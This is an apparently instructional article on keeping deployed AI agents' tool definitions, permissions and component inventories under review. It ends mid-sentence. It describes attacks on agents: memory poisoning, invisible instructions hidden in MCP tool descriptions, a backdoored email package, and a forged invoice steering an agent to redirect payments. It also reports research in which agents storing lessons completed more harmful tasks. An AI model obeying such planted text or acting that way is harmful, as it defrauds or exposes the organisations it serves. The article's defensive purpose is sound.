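# Maintaining and re-authorising the components of deployed AI agents

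## What a deployed agent is made of and why its approval goes out of date

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction of each step. Companies and public bodies use agents to sort support tickets, install software patches, handle purchases and write code. Before an agent starts work, someone in the organisation should review it and approve it for specific tasks with specific permissions. It may then run for months or years. In that time the supplier updates the model, colleagues connect new tools, and the person who asked for the agent may change jobs. Maintaining an agent means tracking these changes and deciding from time to time whether the approval still holds. This new decision, called a re-authorisation, can let the agent continue, reduce its authority or stop it. Authority here means the actions the agent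 is able and permitted to take, on which targets and with which data.

### The components and who can change them

Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a record that also covers prompts, credentials, approval steps, logs, and the agent's owner and purpose. They assume that the model, the framework around it and the tools may each come from a different supplier.

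For maintenance, it is useful to divide an agent into components, the parts that someone can change separately. The model reads the task and picks the next action. The instructions are the text that accompanies every task. A tool is a function the agent can call. The model is given the tool's name, a text description and an input schema (a formal list of the values the tool accepts). An extension, such as a skill, plugin or package, adds instructions, code or both. A memory store holds data that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The agent identity is the account the agent acts under, and credentials are the keys and tokens that prove that identity to other systems.

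An invented example will serve throughout. A manufacturing company runs an agent that processes supplier invoices. The agent takes each invoice from a mailbox, matches it to a purchase order and schedules the payment if the amount is below €5,000 and the supplier is in the company's register. Everything else goes to a clerk. The agent has:

- one hosted model, which runs on the model supplier's machines;
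- 12 tools on 3 servers: five for the accounting system, on a server the company's IT department wrote; four for mail and documents, from a software vendor; three for payments, from the bank;
- 2 skills, one written in-house for matching invoices to orders, the other from a public registry for reading tax fields;
- a memory store with notes on suppliers;
- 4 credentials, for the model, the accounting system, the mailbox and the bank;
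- one owner, Helen Marsh, the accounts-payable manager, who answers for the agent and can suspend it.

Marsh approved the agent in March. Its authorisation baseline is the recorded state of all its components and permissions on that day. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that schedules payments already exceeds that limit.

Four parties can change an agent's components, and three of them need not tell the owner.

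| Component | The organisation | A supplier | The agent itself | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Switches model or version | Updates or withdraws the hosted model | Retrains on its own output, in some research systems | Poisons training data |
| Instructions | Edits the standing text | Ships new defaults with the framework | Writes rules into workspace files | Plants text that the agent copies into those files |
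| Tool | Adds, removes or reconfigures tools | Rewrites the definition or the code behind it | Registers a new server | Takes over a server, or hides instructions in a description |
| Extension | Installs or upgrades it | Publishes a new version | Installs or writes skills | Publishes a malicious skill |
| Memory store | Edits, imports or deletes entries | Changes how the software stores and retrieves | Writes entries in ordinary work | Supplies a document whose false claims the agent stores |
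| Identity and credentials | Grants roles, issues and revokes keys | Changes what a permission covers | Starts sub-agents that may share its access | Steals a key or token |

The agent's own column has no close counterpart in ordinary business software. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write user preferences and rules into workspace files, which later sessions load. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declines when agents retrain their own models or change their own memory and workflows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats agents that install plugins or register servers as a moving target, because someone grants permission to one configuration and the next call comes from another with different capabilities. Marsh's company has blocked the invoice agent from installing extensions or adding servers, so the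 memory store is the only component the agent changes itself.

Attackers often work through something listed in one of the other columns. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a hostile document during a routine web search and stores part of it. The stored text then influences an unrelated session weeks later.

### How a tool reaches the model

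The invoice agent gets all 12 of its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering tools to agents. A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the program that connects the model to it is the client. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The steps below follow the specification page, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

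The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its current tools. For one of the bank's three tools, the definition might read:

```json
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
  "description": "Schedule a transfer to a registered supplier.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
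    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The client passes this text to the model, which relies on the description to decide when to use the tool. To call it, the model outputs the tool's name and input values, which the client sends to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code, which it does not send to the client, and returns a result with an error flag.

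The specification includes no step in which someone approves a tool definition, so an organisation that wants one must build it into the client or its own procedures. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny individual tool calls, and it does not prescribe how to ask them. A definition may also carry annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted.

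A server can change its list of tools at any time. If it supports change notices, it should send one, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice does not identify the tool that changed, and the client then requests the list again. Each list also has a freshness time, five minutes in the specification's example, after which the client is due to fetch it again. In either case, the new definition can go straight to the model unless the client compares it with the approved one. A server may also return different tools depending on the credential in the request, so a reviewer who fetches the list with a personal login may approve a different set from the one the agent receives.

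### Four ways an approval goes out of date

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes changes to the agent (its model or the software around it) from changes to the context of the grant, such as the phase of the task or the conditions of enforcement. Either can make an old grant out of date. Dividing changes into four kinds is more practical for noticing them, because a different person or team tends to hear about each kind.

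**A component changes.** Marsh approved one of the software vendor's mail tools when it searched only the invoice mailbox. In June the vendor extends the tool to search archived mailboxes too, but keeps its name and input schema the same. The agent can now read mailboxes that Marsh's approval didn't cover.

**An agent's authority can grow without a code change.** The invoice agent's account shares a role in the accounting system with twenty clerks. The clerks need to correct suppliers' bank details, so an administrator adds that permission to the role. The agent can now redirect payments, although no version number has changed since March. Dutta and Moharir call this agentic authority drift. To test whether a reviewer could catch it, they made 33 changes to structured records of 13 open-source agents, such as adding tools, broadening permissions, removing approval steps and disabling logs.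 Their comparison program identified the type of change correctly every time, but it compared declared records, so the result covers only growth that somebody writes down. The administrator in the example would have had no reason to update the agent's record.

The six agencies describe a scenario that shows where such growth can lead. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions "only at initial deployment". Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the procurement agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

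**The surroundings change.** Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its operators tested under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions while the model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. Shajari would then reduce the agent's authority, for instance by lowering position limits or letting it only recommend trades. An approval can go out of date very quickly, as when an order passes its check, waits in a queue while conditions worsen, and is sent anyway. Shajari tested the scheme only against a simulated broker. The invoice agent's surroundings change more slowly. After the company buys a Polish subsidiary, the mailbox starts to fill with invoices in a language, and under tax rules, that nobody tested in March.

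**The owner or the purpose disappears.** In September Marsh moves to another division and nobody takes over the agent, or the company hands invoice processing to an outside firm and leaves the agent running with a valid bank credential. In both cases the agent may still work perfectly. Shajari points out that organisations can trust employees with wide access partly because supervision, professional duty and fear of consequences restrain them, and that agents do not inherently have these restraints. A clerk whose manager and job had both gone would ask somebody what to do, but the agent keeps checking the mailbox.

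### Drift toward insecurity

These four kinds of change can accumulate into drift toward insecurity, the gradual loss of security through changes that may each look harmless, with or without an attacker. A mail tool with wider access, a broader role and a missing owner may each draw no comment, but together they leave an agent that can read old correspondence and change bank details with nobody responsible for it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the same process in data access, where team membership changes, permission records go stale, and staff update configurations without a matching review. In its words, "No attacker is required", though attackers exploit the same layers.

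A single attack, by contrast, has an intruder and a point of entry that an investigator can look for. The distinction is less clear when the attack is slow. Chu sorts attacks by whether they take effect within one model call, within one session, cumulatively across sessions, or through training and gradual misalignment. Among the 116 papers in the survey, Chu found no benchmark that tests the last two classes. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but coding error is less likely to explain a complete absence. An owner who finds that the agent no longer matches its baseline should restrict it before investigating whether anyone meant harm.

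An agent can lose quality without becoming less secure. An invoice agent that misreads more dates than it used to is worse at its job, but it is less secure only if the errors defeat a control. The reverse also happens, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents built on seven models perform harmless web and household tasks and store short lessons from them in memory. Without changing the models, they then gave the agents harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 17% of the tasks without the stored lessons and 23% with them, while the GPT-4o agent went from 37% to 50%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of equal length, the GPT-4o agent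 carried out 38%, which suggests that the increase came from the content of the lessons rather than the longer prompt.

The lessons described how to finish tasks but seldom when to refuse them. In a minority of the cases that turned unsafe, memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. A manager who tracked only completion rates would have recorded this as an improvement. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

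### Why a sound first review is not enough

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and other software, divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. It assigns each problem to the earliest stage at which it entered or someone could still have constrained it. The decision to give an agent lasting memory belongs to deployment, misuse of that memory during a task belongs to operation, and a memory fault that appears after an update belongs to maintenance. After an incident, this rule stops investigators from blaming the agent's last action for a problem caused by a change that somebody made three months earlier.

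Chen and colleagues then divide maintenance into three kinds. Model maintenance covers retraining, adaptation, and changes to policies and to the tests used to evaluate the model. The invoice agent needs it in the month when the model supplier replaces one version with the next. Environment maintenance covers changes to the systems the agent uses: redesigned screens, new permission prompts, altered tool interfaces and steps in a different order. The accounting vendor's yearly release is an example. Ecosystem maintenance covers plugins, skills, registries, agent identities and the monitoring layers around them, and so includes a new version of the public tax-field skill.

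The model, environment and ecosystem change at different times, so Marsh's review in March could have been flawless and still not be enough by autumn. She examined one combination of the three, and by autumn the agent is running in another that nobody has examined. The checks also go out of date. Chen and colleagues use the term "stale assurance" for controls and test results that no longer fit the system they were meant to cover, such as a detector tuned to last year's interface. It is important to catch this early because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every later stage of an agent's work inherits the components, permissions and default assumptions accepted at the start. Their design therefore inspects a skill again whenever someone upgrades or modifies it.

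Chen and colleagues offer their framework as a diagnostic aid, not a causal model, and acknowledge that current benchmarks underrepresent change after release. Their case for a separate maintenance stage therefore rests more on reasoning about how agents work than on measured decay in live deployments. Part of the case is organisational, because several parties share control over a deployed agent. Developers shape the model, deployment teams set permissions, operators handle approvals during use, and registry maintainers govern extensions. For the invoice agent, the model supplier knows when the model changes and the registry maintainers know when the skill changes, but neither has a record of what Marsh approved.

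## Naming owners and keeping an inventory of components

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a user works with the output. No party in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works. To maintain an agent, an organisation therefore has to keep its own current list of the agent's components and name people who are responsible for them.

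### Who can change which part

Several parties hold some power over the invoice agent, and each can make the changes below without asking the others.

| Party | For the invoice agent | What it can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The supplier of the hosted model | The model's behaviour, usage limits and withdrawal date |
| Tool or extension publisher | The IT department, the software vendor, the bank, the author of the tax-field skill | Tool definitions, the code behind them, new skill versions |
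| Platform operator | The firm whose software runs the agent | Default instructions, the way memory works, the events that reach the log |
| Deploying organisation | The manufacturing company | Choice of model, instructions, connected tools, roles and keys |
| User | The clerks who take the cases the agent passes on | Corrections and documents that the agent may store in memory |

Contracts tend to assign responsibility to the parties near the bottom of this table. In *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), Treude analysed 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. That works when a programmer checks each suggestion, but it becomes harder to defend as agents plan and carry out larger changes. Model providers can fairly reply that, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes,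 they cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once someone combines their model with particular tools in a particular place. The same paper warns that risk management suffers when the responsible party lacks practical control.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The same applies to a person inside the company. Marsh cannot stop the bank from rewriting a payment tool, but she can disconnect the bank's server, and she can reasonably answer for whether she did so in time. The inventory should therefore name, for every component, the outside party that can change it and the person inside the company who can disconnect it.

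She also needs to know where to find evidence when something goes wrong. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists the records that can be used to hold each party to account. For the model provider, these are model cards and evaluation reports. For the deploying organisation, they are its policies, role assignments and audit trails. For users, they are the terms of use and the users' own complaints and harm reports.

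Singapore's government framework for agents similarly advises organisations to allocate clear responsibilities, both internally and with outside parties such as model developers, according to the law firm CMS's summary in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework also allows a department to act as an agent's supervisor. A named person is safer, because people in a department rarely notice when none of them is watching the agent. But people go on holiday and change jobs, so a named owner needs a deputy with the same power to suspend the agent. The deputy can cover Marsh's absences and answer the company's questions when she moves to another division in September.

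### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) treats unclear responsibility as a security risk. In one of its scenarios, separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent acted within a narrow remit and the logs are in several places, so investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies advise organisations to write legal accountability and risk ownership into policy, and to decide who is responsible for errors. They also say organisations should use a component only if its owner fully understands and accepts its risks, including possible external effects. Hardly anyone could meet that standard literally for a hosted language model, so in practice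 it is a reason to limit the agent's permissions.

The agencies describe two ways an agent ends up with too much access. First, someone may grant it too much, over-generously or by accident, through misconfiguration, broad entitlements or roles that carry unintended permissions. Their examples include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The invoice agent has the same problem, because it shares its role with twenty clerks. Second, the system may check permissions only once, at start-up. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on stored "allow" decisions, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The agencies therefore want systems to check permission at every request. They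 would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, and would allow delegation only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and another of third-party components. Staff should periodically compare the agent registry with the agents that are live, and systems should reject any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. Tools should come from a list of approved tools and versions, which somebody has to keep current because an outdated list can give an agent access it should not have. They also recommend logging every change of identity or privilege, auditing regularly for drift, and having outsiders review the most privileged systems.

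This advice is sensible but has two gaps for anyone who has to carry it out. The agencies give no interval for "periodically" or "regularly". They also don't specify what a registry entry should contain, and only point readers to general lists of software components, one of which is a 2025 draft that has since been replaced by a final version. The scenarios are illustrations, and the agencies report no tests of how much each measure helps.

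### Finding agents that nobody registered

A registry does not help with agents that are missing from it. In a survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Token Security, reported in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 68% of organisations said they had high visibility of their agents. Yet 82% had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half of the organisations reported high visibility and also found an unknown agent or workflow. Organisations that search harder find more, so the 82% partly reflects good searching. The unknown agents were mostly in internal scripting environments, on language-model platforms, in online business software with built-in automation, and in developers' own workflows.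 Someone can build an agent in any of these without buying anything, so a check at the purchasing stage would miss it.

Organisations already have several tools that might find such agents, but each would miss some of them. The table draws on *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which compares these tools for finding agents on Windows computers.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
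|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections to known AI services | Which program made the connection; models that run locally |
| Software inventory | Installed products | Scripts with no installer; whether anyone uses the product |
| A security vendor's agent discovery | Running products on the vendor's list, per user | Home-made agents |
| Rules about program behaviour | Programs that hold a connection and start command shells | The difference between an agent and ordinary automation |

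Home-made agents are harder to identify than commercial ones. On the test computer, the commercial coding agent Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including installation records, configuration folders and a history of past use. A short Python script that behaved in much the same way left only two, a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started. Behaviour alone cannot show whether such a script is an agent, because a script that isn't one can also contact a package index and then run commands. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. Their program, Agent Detector, checks what the script connects to as well as what it does.

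Agent Detector was tested on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, five times each. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless workload that mimicked an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and detected each agent in most of its five runs. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so it can run hourly on every laptop. However, many providers share network addresses with unrelated services, and Agent Detector can identify these providers only while Windows keeps the looked-up name, which it does for one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If scans are independent, eight hourly scans would miss such an agent about 4% of the time, but an agent that runs once for a few seconds may never appear. The test used one computer and a small set of programs, so it is more useful for showing where each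 kind of evidence fails than for ranking products.

The invoice agent runs on a server, so a laptop scan would miss it. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a method that can find such agents. A scheduled program collects the activity records that AI systems send to monitoring services and compares their sources with the company's registry. When it finds a source with no entry, it creates one with the status "pending review", flags it as needing an owner and a risk rating, and assigns an administrator to follow up. It also logs searches that find nothing, so an auditor can check that the searches took place. The method can't find an agent that sends no activity records.

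The agencies' rule of refusing access to unregistered agents closes part of the gap by blocking them at login. It does little against an agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's login, because the system detects only a permitted user. Any search of the company's list of service accounts and keys can miss such an agent for the same reason.

Searching matters more if agents leave other automation behind them, such as scripts, scheduled jobs and new MCP servers, because staff can deliberately retire only what they have found. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, unapproved items produce new ones equal to 10% of the existing stock each month. If the company retires 5% a month, the stock grows by 5% a month without limit, even if people add nothing. If it retires 15%, the stock levels off, at ten items per employee in their example. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody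 has yet measured how often such items create new ones without a person involved.

When staff find an unknown agent, they can shut it down, replace it, or keep it and give it an owner and a registry entry. Canale and Soulis prefer to tell the agent's user about the company's policy before blocking anything, because they think blocking without good visibility drives people to channels that are harder to see.

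### Two official lists of minimum contents

Software suppliers already have a standard form of inventory, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside a program. Two official documents from 2026 set out the minimum contents of such a list. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, with 50 elements in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which applies to all software and has 17 data fields. It replaces a 2021 version and adds nothing specific to AI. The G7 elements supplement the general ones, and neither document is binding. The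 French agency ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the G7 list to change as the technology does.

| What an owner needs to know | General elements (July) | G7 elements for AI (May) |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages in use | Name, producer, version, identifiers, hash, licence, dependencies | Relies on the general elements |
| Which model runs | Only as a software component | 13 elements, including version, hash and known limitations |
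| What data went into the model | Nothing | 10 elements, including origin and sensitivity |
| Where data goes | Nothing | Flows between components and to outside services |
| Tool descriptions and input schemas | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Permissions the agent holds today | Nothing | A general description of security controls |
| What the agent has stored in memory | Nothing | At most, that a database exists |
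| How much it may do without a person | Nothing | Nothing: the group discussed autonomy and left it out |
| Owner, approval date, expiry | The producer's name | The producer's name |

The G7 group acknowledged that an autonomy element could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do. It left the element out partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. As a result, the list would describe the invoice agent's model in great detail but omit that the agent can schedule payments.

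Timing is another problem. The general document calls for a new SBOM with every version or update of the software, but suppliers don't issue a release when an administrator edits a role. CISA also concedes that online services may change so often that sending a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both sender and recipient. The hosted model and the servers run by the bank and the software vendor are all such services.

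Under the general document, authors should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This rule is worth copying into any inventory, because a blank field could otherwise mean either, or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

Research proposals fill some of the empty rows. Chu proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" with a required hash of the instructions as the agent loads them, an optional hash of the memory's initial state, and the permissions of each connected server. A hash is a short code computed from content, and it changes whenever the content does. The memory hash covers only the initial state, so it doesn't reflect anything the agent stores later. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each skill's declared permissions and dependencies in CycloneDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, so that companies can use the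 vulnerability tools they already have. *AgentBound* (2025) shows how precise a permissions entry should be. It narrows a general capability such as "read files" to a specific folder with read-only or read-write access, and "use the network" to an exact address.

### AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM covers most of what the official lists omit. It is a structured file that refers to existing bills of materials for packages and models, and adds what the agent can do with them. The file has ten groups of fields:

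- agent identity: owner, purpose, version, environment and importance to the business
- model: provider, version and where it runs
- instructions: hashes, rules for changing them, and which inputs the agent may trust
- tools: source, description, permissions, side effects and a risk tier
- memory and data: sources, sensitivity and how long the agent keeps them
- orchestration: the maximum number of steps, and access to code, browser and network
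- autonomy: how freely the agent acts, where a person must approve, and the emergency stop
- other agents: what it may delegate and what memory it shares
- logs: instructions, tool calls, retrieved documents, approvals and memory writes
- provenance: who or what generated the file, when, and with what signature.

Authors can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, and they don't have to disclose the instructions themselves or any passwords. A program uses these fields to compute a risk score out of 100. The score is based on autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, outside exposure, lasting memory and weak governance (for example, a risky tool with no approval step).

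The fields also support an authority graph, which Dutta and Moharir call a tool-permission network. They draw one for AutoGPT, which had the highest score in their study (71). It connects the agent to its tools, the outside systems, the audit log and the human approver. A list of tools doesn't show these connections, which matter because dangerous authority often comes from combining two tools that are harmless separately.

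A program compares two versions of an agent by reading the old and new files and identifying each type of change, such as an added tool, a higher risk tier, more autonomy, longer-lasting memory or a different model provider. A company can run this check before each release and hold back any release that gives the agent more authority. The program correctly identified all 33 test changes, but it can only detect changes to facts that people have entered in the file.

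The other results of the evaluation also call for caution. All 13 records of open-source agents fitted the format, and the records for each type of agent filled more than 75% of the fields on average. Across 16 capabilities, AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for an ordinary SBOM, 1.5 for an AI SBOM and 2 for a machine-learning SBOM. It also had the fields needed to recognise every applicable risk in a library of 52 scenarios, while SBOM-like and AI-SBOM-like records covered 10.5% and 20.9%. But Dutta and Moharir chose the capabilities and scenarios as well as the fields, so a high score was likely. The G7 list would probably score above 1.5 on the same scale, since it covers the origin of datasets in detail. No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether people catch more problems with the file than without it. Rescoring the agents using a second formula with different weights gave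 a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same risk label in only 46% of cases. The risk score can help reviewers decide which agent to review first, but they should not use it to decide whether an agent is safe.

The most practical finding is about how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from an agent's logs. On a scale of 0 to 100, coding agents scored highest, averaging 35, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21. An owner who fills in the log fields honestly may find that nobody could explain an incident if one happened.

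### One record, and what a new tool does to it

The invoice agent's record below is based partly on these formats and adds a deputy and an expiry date, which AgentRiskBOM's core fields lack. Helen Marsh is the owner, Daniel Okafor is her deputy, and either can suspend the agent. The agent's purpose is to match supplier invoices to orders and schedule payments below €5,000. Marsh approved every component on 16 March 2026, and each approval ends on 16 September 2026 unless someone renews it sooner. The hashes are shortened.

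| Component | Source and version | Hash | Permissions | Data reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model supplier, dated version | Unknown: hosted | None of its own | Everything the agent sends it |
| Instructions | Accounts payable, version 4 | 91c2 | None of their own | None |
| Accounting server, 5 tools | IT department, 2.3 | a07e | Read orders and the supplier register; mark invoices as matched | Orders, supplier register |
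| Mail and document server, 4 tools | Software vendor, 5.1 | 3fd8 | Read the invoice mailbox; file documents; forward cases to a clerk | Invoice mailbox and archive |
| Payment server, 3 tools | Bank, 1.8 | c46b | Schedule, list and cancel transfers to registered suppliers | Payment schedule |
| Matching skill | In-house, 1.2 | e5b0 | Use the accounting tools | Invoices, orders |
| Tax-field skill | Public registry, 0.9 | 27fa | Run code without network access | Invoice text |
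| Memory store | Written by the agent | 60d3 on 16 March | Read and write | Notes on suppliers |
| Identity and 4 credentials | Company directory, bank, model supplier | Not applicable | Every permission of the clerk role, listed one by one | Accounting system, mailbox, bank |

The last row lists each of the role's permissions because an administrator could add one without changing the role's name. For the servers, the hash covers the tool definitions because the bank and the software vendor do not share their code. Credentials need owners and expiry dates separate from the agent's.

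Once Marsh signs and dates this table, it becomes the authorisation baseline and nobody edits it. A later approval produces baseline 2, and baseline 1 stays on file so an investigator can see what Marsh had agreed to at any given time.

Now suppose that in July the IT department adds a sixth tool to the accounting server, so that another department's assistant can correct suppliers' details. The invoice agent uses the same server and receives the new tool the next time it fetches the list. A comparison with the baseline shows this:

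```diff
  Accounting server (IT department)
- version 2.3, 5 tools, definitions a07e
+ version 2.4, 6 tools, definitions 58d1
+ new tool: update_supplier
+   writes: supplier register (address, bank details)
+   human approval: none
+   approved for this agent by: nobody
- access to supplier register: read
+ access to supplier register: read and write
```

The payment server hasn't changed, and its row in the record is still correct. But its main safeguard was that the agent could pay only registered suppliers, and the agent can now change the bank details in the register. A forged invoice that asks for "updated bank details" could lead the agent to alter the entry and then pay the forger, all within its permissions. The comparison shows the new tool, but to see the danger, a reviewer has to trace the connection from that tool through the register to the payment tool. An authority graph helps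 with this. Marsh's simplest response is to block `update_supplier` for this agent, which never needed it.

### Keeping the record in line with the running agent

Critics of inventories argue that they are out of date on arrival. In July, the IT department had no reason to think of Marsh's table, and no supplier would have updated it for her. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) makes the general case that a static list no longer suffices for software that loads components while it runs, and proposes adding the state of the running environment and a timeline of changing dependencies. The objection is right about lists that people fill in by hand. It is much weaker against a list that a program generates from the running agent. For the invoice agent, such a program would:

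1. log in with the agent's own credentials and request the tool list from all three servers
2. read the model version from the agent's settings
3. compute hashes of the instructions and skills that the agent has loaded
4. ask the directory, the accounting system and the bank which permissions the agent's accounts hold at that moment
5. compare the results with the baseline and send every difference to Marsh and Okafor.

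A running component that is missing from the baseline should stay blocked until someone approves it. A component that is in the baseline but no longer running may have left behind a valid key, which someone should revoke. If a nightly run had found `update_supplier`, the tool would have been available for a day at most. Even a day is a long time for an agent that can move money, which is a reason to also compare tool definitions before they reach the model.

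*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) adds a record for each run, which separately lists the skills that were installed, those the agent could see and those it activated. If the tax-field skill has not been used since March, Marsh can remove it and have one fewer public component to watch. Someone has to collect and link logs from several systems to produce these records, so a company might keep them only for its riskier agents.

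A generated list cannot include the code behind the bank's tools or the inner workings of the hosted model, and it covers only agents that somebody has already found. A program also cannot work out what an agent is for or whether anyone still wants it. The most serious mistake would be to let the generated list overwrite the baseline. The baseline would then always match the running agent, so Marsh would never receive a difference to decide on, and new tools would in effect be approved without review. The company should therefore keep two documents: a list of what is running, which a program updates every night, and the baseline, which changes only when Marsh or Okafor signs a new one.

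## Re-approving tools when their definitions or behaviour change

The nightly comparison lists the tools whose definitions have changed since Marsh approved them. She then has to decide which changes matter, ideally before the agent uses the changed tool. The comparison misses some changes, because a supplier can rewrite the code behind a tool without changing its published definition.

### A malicious change after approval

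The security company Koi found such a change in `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Its developer had no connection with Postmark but published the package under Postmark's name. Fifteen versions worked normally. According to Koi, the only change in version 1.0.16 was an added line that sent a blind copy of every email to a server the developer controlled. Postmark confirmed both the impersonation and the backdoor.

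The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were using it, but this figure assumes that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from the public registry, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when someone who controls a tool alters it after users have approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists five forms. The attacker may rewrite the tool's description, redirect the tool to another server, put a backdoor behind the same interface, compromise a package the tool depends on, or make a series of small changes that add up. Only a rewritten description is certain to show in the tool's definition. Honest suppliers change their tools in most of the same ways, so an owner needs the same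 checks for honest and malicious changes.

An organisation can check a tool in three ways, each of which detects different changes. It can compare a hash of each new definition with the stored hash of the approved one. It can check whether a changed input schema gives the agent more authority. It can also send the tool test calls, known as probes, and compare the responses with stored ones.

| Change to the tool | Hash of the whole definition | Test for wider authority | Probes |
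|---|---|---|---|
| New description | Detects | Ignores | Miss |
| New optional argument | Detects | Detects | Miss: the stored probes don't use it |
| Fewer values accepted | Detects | Allows by design | May detect, as new errors |
| Same definition, different answers | Misses | Misses | Detect, if a probe triggers the difference |
| Same definition and answers, data copied elsewhere | Misses | Misses | Miss |

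### Pinning the definition

A client pins a tool by hashing the approved definition and comparing that hash with the hash of every definition the server sends later. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that clients ask for approval again whenever a known tool name arrives with a different definition. Package managers already check hashes this way, and phones prompt the user again when an app update needs more permissions. In MCP, by contrast, the user in effect approves only the tool's name, and the server can change everything else.

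A pin covers only the fields that go into its hash. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition can include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, as well as the name, description and input schema. Vercel's AI SDK, a software kit for building AI applications, has two pinning functions, `fingerprintTools` and `detectToolDrift`, which cover the description, input schema and title. They would not detect that a server had withdrawn an annotation marking a tool as read-only. According to comments in the code, which Socket reproduces, developers should capture the baseline at first connection, after a person has reviewed the tools. The application's developer has to store that baseline and decide what happens when a tool no longer matches it.

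Three other details matter in practice:

- The client should store each hash under both the server and the tool name, because tool names are unique only within a server. Otherwise a hostile server can offer its own `read_file` and receive calls meant for another tool.
- It should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that harmless reformatting doesn't look like a change.
- It should compare on every fetch, before the model receives the definition, and not only in the nightly run.

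A hash records what the server sent, which may differ from what the reviewer read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* describes instructions written in special characters that an approval screen does not display but the model still receives. If Marsh approves a description containing these characters, the pin will preserve them. Her approval screen should therefore reveal or reject invisible characters.

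### Signed definitions

A pin can't help on first contact, when there is no approved version to compare with. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that suppliers sign their tool definitions, so that a client can check who published a tool as well as whether it has changed. Their scheme works as follows:

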